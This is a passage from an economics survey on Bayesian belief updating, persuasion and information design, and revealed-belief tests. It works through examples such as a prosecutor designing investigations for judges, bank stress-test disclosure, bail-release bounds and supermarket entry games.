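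Option prices may also reveal risk-neutral beliefs imprecisely. Schneider, Trojani and colleagues (2026), in *What can you really tell from option prices?*, show that the traded options do not bound the error in standard measures of risk-neutral variance. Estimated probabilities of moderate returns should have smaller errors, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and many options have strikes near those returns.

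### Wrong priors and overreaction

A wrong prior probably doesn't explain these results. If investors start with the wrong odds but read later news correctly, their odds are always the correct odds times a constant. This has the same effect as a different φ, so the limit of p* squared still applies, with a small change if investors are much too optimistic. Augenblick and Lazarus conclude that either beliefs or φ must repeatedly overshoot and then reverse.

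They tried to separate the two with monthly regressions. Excess movement was higher when the index had risen strongly over the past year and when share prices were far from their usual ratio to dividends, which they treat as signs of overreaction. Excess movement had no detectable relation to the volatility of a measure of risk aversion or to the volume of options traded. This favours overreaction, though a poor measure of risk aversion would give the same result.

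Excess movement was also greater for options with longer maturities. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) offers the explanation that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. News about where the index will be in ten months is usually weak evidence, and investors who treat it as strong will have to revise their beliefs again.

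### When nobody holds the market's belief

Augenblick and Lazarus apply the test to the market as if it were one person. If traders share a prior and can trade claims on every outcome, prices can bring them all to the same posterior, and that posterior is the market's belief. If their priors differ, the belief implied by prices is an average that depends on who has the most money, and it can change even when no trader's belief changes.

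Martin and Papadimitriou (2019), in *Sentiment and speculation in a market with heterogeneous beliefs*, model this with investors who never learn. Each has a fixed opinion about the probability that any day's news will be good, and these opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Optimists borrow to buy shares and pessimists sell short. Good news makes the optimists richer, so their opinions count for more in the next day's price. After t days, m of them good, the average opinion weighted by wealth is

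(m + 1)/(t + 2).

The implied probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one good day. A single Bayesian learning about a coin of unknown bias would revise her belief in the same way, but here the change comes only from money moving between traders.

Suppose a claim pays $1 if the next two days both bring bad news, and good and bad news are in fact equally likely. The correct belief starts at 1/4 and has an expected movement of 0.1875. The wealth-weighted belief starts at 1/3, then goes to 2/3 after one bad day or to zero after a good one. Its expected movement is 0.25, which is a third more than that of the correct belief and also more than the wealth-weighted belief's initial uncertainty of 0.222.

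The effect on prices can be much larger. Martin and Papadimitriou describe a bond that pays $100 unless 50 days in a row bring bad news, in which case it defaults and pays $30. The median investor puts the chance of default below one in 10¹⁵, yet the bond starts at $95.63 and falls to $91.62 after one bad day. Almost half the investors sell it short at the start. Most of them don't expect a default, but they know that a bad day would enrich the pessimists and lower the price, and they plan to buy the bond back soon.

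Augenblick and Lazarus think differences in belief may partly explain the excess movement in options. Martin and Papadimitriou's mechanism probably cannot explain all of the excess. Their investors disagree about how many good days to expect, but agree that, for any number of good days, every order of good and bad days is equally likely. They therefore agree on how likely the news is given where the index ends up, and differ only in their priors about the end point. Because the market's belief follows Bayes' rule, its odds between two neighbouring end points are the correct odds times a constant, a case the bound already covers. Differences in belief could break the bound only if investors also disagreed about what the news means.

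## A sender persuading an audience with different thresholds

The martingale condition limits how often news can raise a belief to a given level, whoever produces the news. A prosecutor, lobbyist or bank regulator who decides what evidence an audience will see can take this limit into account. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) derives the sender's best choice when the sender and the audience share a prior.

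### A prosecutor and a judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows the design, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

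If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones, so the probability of an incriminating result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the defendants with that result are guilty, so the judge's belief in their guilt rises to exactly 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

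No investigation can do better, because the limit from the first section, p/t, is the prior of 0.3 divided by the threshold of 0.5, or 60%. The prosecutor reaches this limit because an exonerating result lowers the judge's belief in guilt to zero, while an incriminating one raises it only to the threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best signal usually has both features. When the audience takes the action the sender likes least, it is certain that the action is right, and when it remains uncertain, it is indifferent between two actions.

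The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70% of the time. With the investigation, she is right in all of the 40% of cases where she acquits and in half of the 60% where she convicts, which is again 70%.

The solution can be read from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is zero below 0.5 and one from 0.5 upwards. An investigation splits the prior into beliefs that average 0.3, and the prosecutor's expected payoff is the average height of the graph at those beliefs. For two beliefs, this is the height at 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points. His highest possible expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. The closure rises in a straight line from zero to one as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. Its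 height at 0.3 is 0.6, and the investigation should produce the beliefs at the two ends of the sloping line, 0 and 0.5. A sender can gain from persuasion if and only if the closure is above the graph at the prior.

The prosecutor must commit to his investigation and cannot hide its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, as it does in the United States for evidence that favours the accused, or where researchers must register a medical trial before starting it. They also show that a sender who cannot commit never does better than one who can. An observer who knows the prior and the threshold and sees convictions in more than 60% of cases can therefore reject the model without knowing how the prosecutor and the judge communicated.

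### Where the common prior enters

The judge's prior determines which evidence will convince her, and the prosecutor's prior determines how often he expects to find such evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow can use a single graph because the two priors are the same.

Suppose instead that the prosecutor's prior is 0.5 and the judge's is still 0.3, but they agree on the likelihoods. An incriminating result convinces the judge only if it is at least 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The investigation described above is still the prosecutor's best choice because it just meets this requirement. But the prosecutor now expects convictions in 71% of cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7), while the judge expects them in 60%.

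The actual conviction rate depends on how many defendants are guilty. Suppose the prosecutor and the judge both have a prior of 0.3, but only 20% of defendants are guilty. The judge then convicts 54% of defendants, and only 37% of those are guilty. She is right in 66% of cases, but would have been right in 80% if she had acquitted everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, the audience may not be fully rational. A rational audience whose prior is wrong could suffer the same harm.

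Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers an inexperienced prosecutor who does not know the prior probability of guilt, facing an experienced judge who does. Overestimating the prior hurts the prosecutor much more than underestimating it. If he overestimates it as 0.35, he lets 54% of innocent defendants get an incriminating result. The judge's belief after such a result is then only 0.44, so she acquits everyone. If he underestimates it as 0.25, he lets a third of innocent defendants get one, and the judge still convicts 53% of all defendants. For problems with two states, Rosenthal identifies the worst priors for such a sender and the best signals to use. A cautious prosecutor would leave a margin for error, so he may be trying to persuade the judge even when clearly more than half of convicted defendants are guilty.

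### Two judges with different thresholds

Suppose a second judge decides a separate charge against the same defendant, based on the same facts. Judge 1 still convicts at a belief of 0.5, but Judge 2 needs 0.6. Both have a prior of 0.3, and the prosecutor earns one unit for each conviction.

If he can only present evidence publicly, the judges always share a belief. His payoff is zero when this belief is below 0.5, one when it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and two when it is 0.6 or more. The concave closure of this payoff is a straight line from zero at a belief of 0 to two at a belief of 0.6. The line is above his payoff of one at 0.5, so inducing that belief is never optimal. At the prior of 0.3, the line gives his best expected payoff, which is 1.0. He achieves it with a public investigation that moves the shared belief to 0.6 half of the time and to zero otherwise, so both judges convict half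 of the defendants.

The prosecutor can do better by reporting to each judge in private. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that if each receiver cares only about her own action and the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, the sender can solve each receiver's problem separately. Judge 1 will convict at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of defendants and Judge 2 at most 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which adds up to 1.1 convictions per defendant. These limits hold whatever the other judge learns, so no scheme can produce more convictions.

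To reach this total, the prosecutor gives both judges an incriminating report on every guilty defendant. He also gives Judge 1 such a report on 3/7 of the innocent defendants and Judge 2 on 2/7 of them. The simplest version chooses Judge 2's innocent defendants from among Judge 1's. The table compares this scheme with the alternatives:

| Scheme | Both convict | Only Judge 1 convicts | Neither convicts | Convictions per defendant |
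|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| The truth | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.6 |
| Public evidence designed for Judge 1 alone | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Best public evidence | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Best private reports | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.1 |

Private reports are better for the prosecutor because Judge 1 will tolerate more innocent defendants among those she convicts than Judge 2 will. If the prosecutor made his reports to Judge 1 public, the extra innocent defendants would lower Judge 2's belief in guilt from 0.6 to 0.5, and she would never convict.

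The scheme works only if the judges don't compare reports. If they do and only Judge 1's report is incriminating, they know the defendant is innocent. So judges who compare reports convict only when both are incriminating, and the total falls to 1.0, the same as with the best public evidence.

Under the private scheme, every defendant whom Judge 1 alone convicts is innocent. Under a public signal, between 50% and 60% of such defendants should be guilty, because Judge 1 alone convicts only when the judges' shared belief in guilt is at least 0.5 and below 0.6. An observer who sees the verdicts and later learns the truth can therefore reject the hypothesis that the signal was public. The test for cycles of choices from the first section could not reject it, because Judge 2 never convicts a defendant whom Judge 1 acquits.

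To rule out shared beliefs from the verdicts alone, an observer must know the prior. Judge 2 convicts half of the defendants and Judge 1 alone convicts another tenth. If the judges shared every belief, their average belief would have to be at least 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.35. This contradicts a prior of 0.3, but an observer who did not know the prior could explain the same verdicts with public evidence and a prior of, say, 0.4.

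If all of Judge 1's lone convictions are wrong, different priors cannot explain the verdicts as responses to public evidence. Evidence that appeared only for innocent defendants would lead any judge who understood it to acquit, whatever her prior. But suppose 40% of the defendants whom only Judge 1 convicted were guilty. If Judge 1 had a prior of 0.4 and Judge 2 a prior of 0.3, they could have seen the same evidence and reached different verdicts. Data on choices and outcomes can therefore separate private information from different priors only in some cases.

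Kamenica and Gentzkow's method does not extend easily to receivers who care about each other's actions and get private signals. In an auction, for example, a bidder with a given belief about an item's value may bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed.

### Persuading people with different priors

Alonso and Câmara's analysis covers a sender and a receiver who have different priors and agree on the likelihoods. Let p_S(θ) and p_R(θ) be the sender's and receiver's prior probabilities of state θ, and let q_S(θ) and q_R(θ) be their posteriors after the same signal. Define r(θ) = p_R(θ)/p_S(θ). Then

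q_R(θ) = q_S(θ) × r(θ) / [sum over all states θ′ of q_S(θ′) × r(θ′)].

By Bayes' rule, each person's posterior for a state is proportional to their prior times the likelihood. Multiplying the sender's posterior by r(θ) therefore replaces the sender's prior with the receiver's and leaves the likelihood unchanged. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. With two states, this is the same as the constant gap in log-odds from the first section.

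Suppose the prosecutor's prior is 0.5 and the judge's is 0.3. The ratio r is then 0.6 for guilt and 1.4 for innocence. If the evidence raises the prosecutor's belief in guilt to 0.7, the judge's belief rises to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.42) = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts whenever the prosecutor's belief is at least 0.7. The prosecutor can redraw the graph in terms of his own belief, with the step at 0.7, and find that the probability of conviction is 0.5/0.7, the 71% found above.

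The formula does not contain the likelihoods, so an observer who knows both priors and one person's posterior can calculate the other's without knowing the signal. This is a strict test of whether two people saw the same signal and read it the same way. The tests based on frequencies need many occasions, but a single pair of posteriors can violate the formula. Alonso and Câmara point out that when people disagree about the likelihoods, one person's posteriors may not determine the other's.

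Disagreement also gives the sender a new reason to provide information. In the example from the first section, a politician expects a policy's benefit to be 1.1, a bureaucrat expects 1.7, and a pilot study can reveal whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. Suppose the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, and the politician wants as much effort as possible. If they shared a prior, she would expect no gain from a pilot, because on average it would leave his expectation unchanged.

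With their actual priors, she gains from the pilot even though he is already more optimistic than she is. His effort would rise to 1.83 if the pilot showed that the benefit is not 1.5, and fall to 1.5 if it showed that it is. She gives the first result a probability of 0.9, so she expects his effort to average 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. He gives it a probability of only 0.6, so he expects his effort to average 1.7, its current level. She would not want a study that revealed everything, because she would expect it to reduce his effort to 1.1.

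Alonso and Câmara prove that this is typical. If there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals the expected value of the state, and the sender always wants a higher action, then for almost every pair of priors some experiment benefits the sender. When a common prior would give the sender no reason to experiment, the sender's best experiment is one where the sender assigns more probability than the receiver does to the results that lead to higher actions. Whether the sender actually gains depends on whose prior is closer to the truth. If the bureaucrat is right about the policy, repeated pilots of this kind would leave average effort at 1.7.

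### What each side expects the evidence to do

The politician is unusual in expecting her pilot to move the bureaucrat's estimate away from her own. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) find conditions under which each person expects evidence to move the other's estimate towards their own starting estimate on average, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

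The prosecutor with a prior of 0.5 gives an incriminating result a probability of 0.71. The judge's belief is 0.5 after such a result and zero otherwise, so the prosecutor expects it to rise from 0.3 to an average of 0.36. If the investigation revealed the truth, he would expect it to average 0.5. The judge expects the prosecutor's belief to fall from 0.5 to an average of 0.42, or to 0.3 if the investigation revealed the truth. Both also expect the gap between their beliefs to shrink from 0.2. The prosecutor expects an average gap of 0.14, and the judge expects 0.12.

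The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still widen the gap. If two people start at 0.1 and 0.3 and see evidence that is five times as likely under guilt as under innocence, their beliefs rise to 0.36 and 0.68, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.32.

The theorem always holds with only two states. With more states, it requires one person to be consistently more optimistic than the other, meaning that the ratio of their priors rises steadily with the state. It also requires signals that can be ranked from bad news to good. The politician's pilot fails the second condition because the result "not 1.5" could mean either the lowest benefit or the highest.

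These results suggest a way to look for different priors before any evidence arrives. Suppose an observer asks Ana what she expects Ben's forecast to be after next month's trial report. If they share a prior and neither has private information, her answer must equal Ben's current forecast. If their priors differ and the conditions hold, her answer should lie between his forecast and hers. The observer would first have to rule out private information, which would also lead Ana to expect Ben's forecast to move towards hers.

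Kartik and colleagues use this similarity to derive a prediction for markets where buyers and sellers share a common prior but sellers know more. Suppose a firm with private information about its product can pay for a public test, and buyers infer that firms taking the test have better products on average. The worst firm that takes the test benefits from being in this group, but it expects the result to bring buyers' estimates down towards its own, and a more informative test to bring them down further. Firms should therefore be less willing to take more informative tests, and an observer could check this by comparing certifiers.

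### Bank stress tests

Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, apply similar reasoning to regulators who test whether banks could survive a crisis and must decide how much to publish. In their model, a bank suffers a loss if its cash falls below 1, and it can insure against this by selling its risky asset for at least 1. If the banks' assets are worth at least 1 on average, the regulator need not publish anything, since buyers will pay the average price and every bank can insure itself. Publishing everything would do harm, because nobody would pay 1 for a weak bank's asset. If the average is below 1, no bank can insure itself unless the regulator discloses something. Suppose that, out of 100 banks, 30 have assets worth 1.3 and 70 have assets worth 0.8. If the regulator gives a high score to all the strong banks and to 45 of the weak ones, the assets of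 high-scoring banks are worth exactly 1 on average, and 75 banks can sell. This depends on the regulator and the buyers sharing a prior. If buyers thought that only 25 banks were strong, they would value the assets of high-scoring banks at 0.97, and no bank could insure itself.

When banks know what their own assets are worth, the strongest will not sell at a price of 1, so the regulator may need several scores. *Adversarial coordination and public information design* (Inostroza and Pavan, 2025) studies many investors who have private information and may refuse to fund a bank. A policymaker who expects them to respond in the worst possible way should choose a disclosure that leads them all to take the same action. There is little evidence on whether real stress tests follow such rules. Goldstein and Leitner report that stress tests give markets new information and move prices, but that other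 interventions make it hard to measure the costs and benefits of disclosure. For example, the US tests of 2009 came with a government guarantee of capital for banks that could not raise it privately.

### Detecting an unseen sender

In all these cases, the observer knows who the sender is. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, asks whether a person's choices could show that somebody unseen is choosing her information. The observer knows the person's payoffs and prior and sees how often she makes each choice in each state, so the observer can calculate her average belief when she makes each choice. For example, a judge's average belief that the defendants she convicts are guilty equals the share of them who are guilty.

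Mensch assumes that a sender provides information only if doing so makes the sender strictly better off. Without this assumption, any information could be trivially explained by a sender who did not care what the person did. The data must then meet two conditions. Each choice must be the best one given the person's belief when she makes it, which is an obedience constraint. There must also be no way to rearrange her beliefs so that she sometimes stays at her prior but still makes each choice as often in each state as she does in the data.

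Mensch illustrates the second condition with a person whose prior is 0.5 and who has four options. Option a is best when her belief is below 0.2, b between 0.2 and 0.6, c between 0.6 and 0.8, and d above 0.8. Suppose she chooses b three quarters of the time, with a belief of 0.4, and c one quarter of the time, with a belief of 0.8. These beliefs average to her prior, as they should, and each choice is the best one for its belief.

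No sender who gains from persuasion would have chosen this signal. The sender could have replaced the belief 0.4 with a belief of 0.2 a third of the time and 0.5 two thirds of the time. These average 0.4, and the person would still choose b at both, so the sender would earn the same on average. But the person would then stay at the prior of 0.5 half of the time. A sender who gains from persuasion earns less than average at the prior, and so must earn more than average over the other occasions, when the belief is 0.2 or 0.8. The sender would therefore have done better to produce only the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8, each half of the time. With Mensch's illustrative payoffs, the sender earns 0.5 from the observed signal, 0.2 from giving no information and 0.8 from this better signal.

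Mensch proves that, with a single set of options, obedient choices can fail the test only if the person sometimes chooses what she would have chosen without information, while holding a belief that could have moved further from the prior without changing her choice. A judge who sometimes acquits guilty defendants fails, because her belief in guilt when she acquits is above zero and could have been lower. A judge who always learns the truth passes, because a sender who wanted justice would tell her everything.

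The test is stricter if the observer assumes that the sender cares only about the verdict. The judge who always learns the truth then fails the test. She convicts 30% of defendants, and the prosecutor could get the same conviction rate by raising her belief in guilt to only 0.5 for 30% of defendants, lowering it to zero for 20%, and telling her nothing about the other half.

Observing the same person with several sets of options also makes the test stricter. In another of Mensch's examples, the prior is 1/2, option a is best for beliefs below 1/3, b for beliefs between 1/3 and 2/3, and c for higher beliefs. When only a and b are available, or only b and c, the person learns the truth. When all three are available, she learns only enough to move her belief to 1/3 or 2/3, and chooses a or c. Each of these patterns passes the test on its own, but no single sender could want all three. Revealing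 the truth with the two smaller sets implies that the sender prefers a to b in one state and c to b in the other. A sender with those preferences would also have revealed the truth when all three options were available.

Mensch assumes that the sender shares the person's prior, but the general test cannot check this. By the equivalence in the first section, changing a sender's prior has the same effect as rescaling the sender's payoffs in each state. For example, a prosecutor with a prior of 0.5 who earns one unit for each conviction behaves like one with a prior of 0.3 who earns 1.67 for convicting a guilty defendant and 0.71 for convicting an innocent one. Both prosecutors pass Mensch's test because it lets the sender's payoffs depend on the state in any way. An observer would need to know the sender's payoffs to detect a different prior. If she knows that the politician simply wants more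 effort and that the bureaucrat's effort equals his expectation, a costly pilot is evidence that their priors differ.

The test also requires data on the true state, which observers often lack. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) work out which priors remain possible when the observer sees only how often a person makes each choice.

### Evidence outside the laboratory

Most direct tests of persuasion come from experiments in which the researcher sets the prior, and Mensch describes the other evidence as sparse. *Quality Disclosure and Regulation* (Vatter, 2025), one of the few examples he cites, studies the quality scores of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Vatter's 2022 draft finds that consumers know little about the quality of plans and that quality is inefficiently low. In the published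 version, a simple redesign of the scores increases total welfare by the equivalent of 3.7 monthly premiums, and a single pass-or-fail certificate would achieve 98% of the welfare that the scores can produce. Vatter explains in a policy brief that, until recently, empirical economists mostly measured the effects of existing disclosures, such as those about schools, hospitals and groceries, without asking how best to design them.

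These results do not test the persuasion model. Mensch points out that Vatter assumes a form for the optimisation problem and then estimates its parameters, and that the scores can only group plans of neighbouring quality. If there were many degrees of guilt, such a rule would rule out the prosecutor's more flexible scheme. The scores also change plan quality, since more than half of the welfare gain comes from insurers improving their plans to reach the threshold, whereas the prosecutor's investigation does not affect how many defendants are guilty. An observer applying the limit p/t to health plans would therefore have to use the share of good plans under the new scores, not the share before.

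Industry-funded research may be a better place to look for the effects of different priors. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbying group that commissions a public study to influence a politician who wants the best policy. The group's ideal policy depends partly on the facts and partly on a fixed goal. Under a common prior, the group should commission a fully revealing study if the facts have more than half the weight in its ideal policy, and no study if they have less. But industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry more than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort the results, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the example. Different priors are another possible explanation, since Alonso and Câmara find that they often make a partly revealing study the best choice.

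Alonso and Câmara also describe a possible case from American policing, in which some local departments ran trials of body-worn cameras. The designers of the trials wanted legislators to approve a proposed set of rules. Critics argued that officers who watched the video before writing their reports would be influenced by it. The designers could have had some officers write first at no extra cost, but they let every officer watch first, so the trials could not measure this influence. Alonso and Câmara treat this as a strategic choice to reveal less. Designers who shared the legislators' prior might have made the same choice if they cared only about getting approval, just as the prosecutor prefers an investigation that does not reveal everything. To tell whether different priors explain the choice, an observer would need to know what the designers and the legislators each expected the missing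 comparison to show.

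## Choices observed without the information behind them: bail, auctions and market entry

In the persuasion examples, the observer knows who supplied the evidence, but more often she sees only what people did. Court records show how often a judge grants bail, but not what the judge had read or heard about each defendant. An economist can still test whether any information could have led people with known payoffs and a common prior to make these choices.

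### A judge who releases too many defendants

Doval and colleagues use bail to motivate their analysis, and a numerical example shows how the test works. Suppose half of all defendants would reoffend if released. Relative to detention, the judge's payoff is 2 from releasing a defendant who would not reoffend and −3 from releasing one who would. If she thinks the probability of reoffending is r, her expected payoff from release is 2 × (1 − r) − 3 × r, so she releases the defendant when r is at most 0.4.

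Let q be the share of defendants she releases. Her belief is at most 0.4 when she releases and at most 1 when she detains. By the martingale condition these beliefs average to the prior, so

0.5 ≤ 0.4 × q + (1 − q),

which gives q ≤ 5/6. A judge who releases 90% contradicts the model, whatever she knew about each case. This is the limit p/t from the first section in another form, because she needs a belief of at least 0.6 that the defendant is safe, and 0.5/0.6 is 5/6. She reaches the limit if she releases every safe defendant and two thirds of the others, and detains only people she is certain would reoffend. There is no lower limit, since a judge who knew nothing would detain everybody.

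The same test can be written as a set of inequalities. Let x be the share of all defendants whom she releases and who would reoffend, and y the share whom she releases and who would not. Then

2y − 3x ≥ 0

3 × (0.5 − x) − 2 × (0.5 − y) ≥ 0.

These are *obedience constraints*. If an adviser tells the judge only "release" or "detain", the first inequality means that she is willing to follow the advice to release, and the second that she is willing to follow the advice to detain. A release rate q is consistent with the model if some x and y between 0 and 0.5 add up to q and satisfy both inequalities. At q = 0.9, y is at most 0.5, so x is at least 0.4 and the first inequality fails.

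A real judge has far more information than one word of advice, but the constraints still apply to her, because if releasing is her best choice for every file on which she releases, it is also her best choice on average over those files. Conversely, an adviser who knew the truth could produce any x and y that satisfy the constraints.

### When the observer also sees outcomes

Suppose court records show that the judge released 60% of defendants and that 45% of those released reoffended. Her *revealed posterior* for release is 0.45. This is the average probability of reoffending that a correct Bayesian would have assigned when choosing release. She would have done better to detain everyone she released, because releasing them gave her 2 × 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.25 on average.

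Caplin and Martin (2015) named the general condition "no improving action switches". If a person would have had a higher average payoff by taking action b every time she chose action a, no information can explain her choices. They also proved the converse, that if no such switch would have helped, her choices fit a Bayesian who had some information. The condition is the obedience constraint applied to data on both choices and states.

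The test is lenient because mistakes can cancel out. A judge who released some defendants at a known risk of 0.6 would pass if she released enough others at a risk of 0.1.

Bail records also don't show whether a detained defendant would have reoffended, but an observer who knows the prior can calculate the rate among those detained. Suppose half of all defendants would reoffend if released, and the judge releases 60%, of whom 30% reoffend. Then of every 100 defendants, 50 would reoffend, and 18 of those are released. The other 32 are among the 40 she detains, so her revealed posterior for detention is 0.8 and she passes.

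### The general test for one person

Doval and colleagues consider an observer with less data, who knows how often a person takes each action but not the state on any occasion. For each action, they find the set of beliefs at which that action is best. A prior is consistent with the choices if and only if it is an average of beliefs, one from each set, weighted by how often the person takes each action. They prove that the observer can check this with a finite list of linear inequalities.

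With two states, the prior must lie between the weighted average of the lowest beliefs that justify each action and the weighted average of the highest such beliefs. This calculation gave 5/6 in the bail case.

With three states, the observer has to check how much the person favours one action over another, as well as how likely she thinks each state is. For example, if she tries to guess the true state and names each one a third of the time, she must think a state at least 1/3 likely whenever she names it. Her prior must therefore have given each state a probability of at least 1/9, whatever she learned. Her prior probabilities for any two states can also differ by at most 1/2.

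With four or more states, further conditions can appear, but problems with two actions still have a simple solution. Suppose that releasing a defendant is worth 2 if they commit no crime, −1 if they commit a minor offence and −5 if they commit a serious one. Half of defendants would commit no crime, a quarter would commit a minor offence and a quarter a serious one. To find the highest possible release rate, we first release everyone who would commit no crime, which gives a surplus of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Releasing all the minor offenders reduces the surplus by 0.25. The remaining 0.75 can offset the release of serious offenders equal to 0.75 / 5 = 0.15 of all defendants, so the judge can release at most 90%. Doval and colleagues give a formula for this maximum and for the corresponding minimum.

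### Did two people see the same evidence?

Doval and colleagues extend the test to groups. Suppose each person's payoff depends only on the state and her own action. They show that public information can explain the group's choices if and only if a single person whose payoff was the sum of theirs could have made all the same choices given some information.

Suppose two judges review the same defendants, half of whom would reoffend. Judge A releases defendants whose risk of reoffending she believes is at most 0.4, and Judge B releases those whose risk he believes is at most 0.6. A releases 80% of the defendants and B releases everyone. Each release rate is possible on its own, since A could release up to 5/6 of the defendants and B would release everyone if he had no information beyond the prior. But if the judges always shared a belief, it would be at most 0.4 for the 80% whom both release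 and at most 0.6 for the rest, for an average of at most 0.44. Their beliefs must average to the prior of 0.5, so they can't always share a belief.

A must have private information. For example, B may know nothing, while A estimates a risk of 0.4 for 80% of the defendants and 0.9 for the rest. The test for cycles would miss this, as it does with the two judges in the persuasion example, and the conclusion depends on knowing the prior.

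### From one judge to a game

In most markets, a person's best action also depends on what other people do, and hence on what they know. *Bayes correlated equilibrium* extends the obedience constraints to this case. It is a joint distribution of states and everyone's actions in which each state has the same probability as in the common prior, and nobody who knows only her own recommended action can gain by choosing another.

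Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, use the concept to describe every outcome that can arise when players may have seen more signals than the analyst knows about. The proof follows the same lines as for the judge. In any equilibrium under any information structure, each player's action is optimal given her signals and the other players' strategies. The action is therefore also optimal on average over the signals that lead her to choose it, so the outcome satisfies the obedience constraints. Conversely, given any joint distribution that satisfies these constraints, a mediator who knows the state can draw the actions from it and privately tell each player hers. These recommendations are themselves an information structure, and obeying them is an equilibrium.

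The concept covers all possible information structures because its mediator knows things that no player knows. Bergemann and Morris (2013) concede in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information* that such a mediator looks contrived as a starting point.

The constraints are easy to check because the payoffs are known, so each constraint is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities. Linear programming can determine whether any probabilities satisfy all of them at once. Calculating the equilibria for one given information structure is often harder, because the analyst has to find every combination of actions in which each player's choice is best given the others'.

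### Two supermarkets and a town

Suppose two supermarket chains decide at the same time whether to open in a town. Demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. A chain that opens alone earns 3 if demand is strong and loses 1 if it is weak. If both open, each earns 2 less, so each earns 1 if demand is strong and loses 3 if it is weak.

Both can open in at most two thirds of towns. If they both open in every strong town, which is half of all towns, each gains an average of 0.5 per town across all towns. That is enough to cover a loss of 3 in weak towns that make up another sixth of the total. Keeping one of them out of some strong towns would not raise the limit, because the extra profit would let both open in too few additional weak towns to make up for the strong towns lost.

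| What the chains know | Towns where both open |
|---|---|
| Both know demand | 50% |
| Neither knows anything | 0%, or 25% if each opens at random half the time |
| Anything at all | 0% to 67% |

The analyst can also infer payoffs from the chains' choices. Suppose she doesn't know c, the amount competition costs each chain, and sees both chains in 60% of towns and neither in the rest. Demand is strong in only half of towns, so at least a tenth of all towns must have both chains despite weak demand. Obedience then requires 0.5 × (3 − c) ≥ 0.1 × (1 + c), which gives c ≤ 2.33. If she assumed that both chains knew demand, no value of c could explain the 60%, because neither chain would open in a weak town. She might then mistake the chains' lack of information for irrationality.

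Having both chains in the same towns doesn't show that they like each other's company, since shared information about demand has the same effect. Bergemann and Morris (2013) study this problem in games where each person's best action is

r × (expected average action) + s × (expected state) + k.

Averaging over everyone and applying the martingale condition gives an average action of (s × average state + k)/(1 − r), whatever people know, so information can change only how actions vary around that average. More precise public signals make people's actions much more alike, while more precise private signals tie each action more closely to the state and usually make people's actions less alike. Bergemann and Morris find that, without restrictions on the information, an analyst cannot tell from data on actions and states whether people want to match each other (r above zero) or to differ (r below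 zero). Knowing that people have at least a certain amount of information sometimes makes this possible.

### Estimates of entry

Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2023), in *Estimation of discrete games with weak assumptions on information*, used this approach to estimate a model of entry in the Italian supermarket industry, including the effect of large malls on local grocery stores. They assumed that each firm knew its own payoffs and allowed for any further information, which gave a set of parameter values instead of a single estimate. They found that such sets are informative even in simple games where markets do not differ much in observable ways. Their estimates and predictions also differed from those under the assumption that every firm knew its rivals' payoffs.

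Grieco (2014) had reached a similar conclusion for American grocery stores with a different method, which lets the information structure vary within a flexible family. *Discrete Games with Flexible Information Structures* reports that stricter assumptions about information could give qualitatively misleading predictions about how the market would respond to a change.

A supermarket can also see whether its rival has opened, and can close if it regrets its decision. In the table, when neither chain knows anything and each opens at random, both open in a quarter of towns. Once each sees the other, it expects to lose 1 and would want to close. Koh (2021) therefore keeps only outcomes in which no one would want to change their decision after seeing what the others did. This rules out some Bayes correlated equilibria and so narrows the estimates. Koh applied it to the entry decisions of McDonald's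 and Burger King in the United States, where each chain can see the other's restaurants and both stay open.

### What bids reveal about the value of an oil lease

Auction records seldom show what the bidders knew, and the same bids can imply very different values for the item sold, depending on what the analyst assumes the bidders knew. Suppose two companies submit sealed bids for an oil lease that is worth the same to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid. Let V be the average value of a lease, R the average winning bid and B the highest bid anybody makes.

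V must be at least R, or the bidders would lose money on average and would do better not to bid. There is also an upper limit. Either company could have bid just above B every time, won every lease and earned V − B on average. Obedience requires that neither would gain by this, so each must already earn at least V − B. Together they earn V − R, and therefore

V − R ≥ 2 × (V − B), or V ≤ 2B − R.

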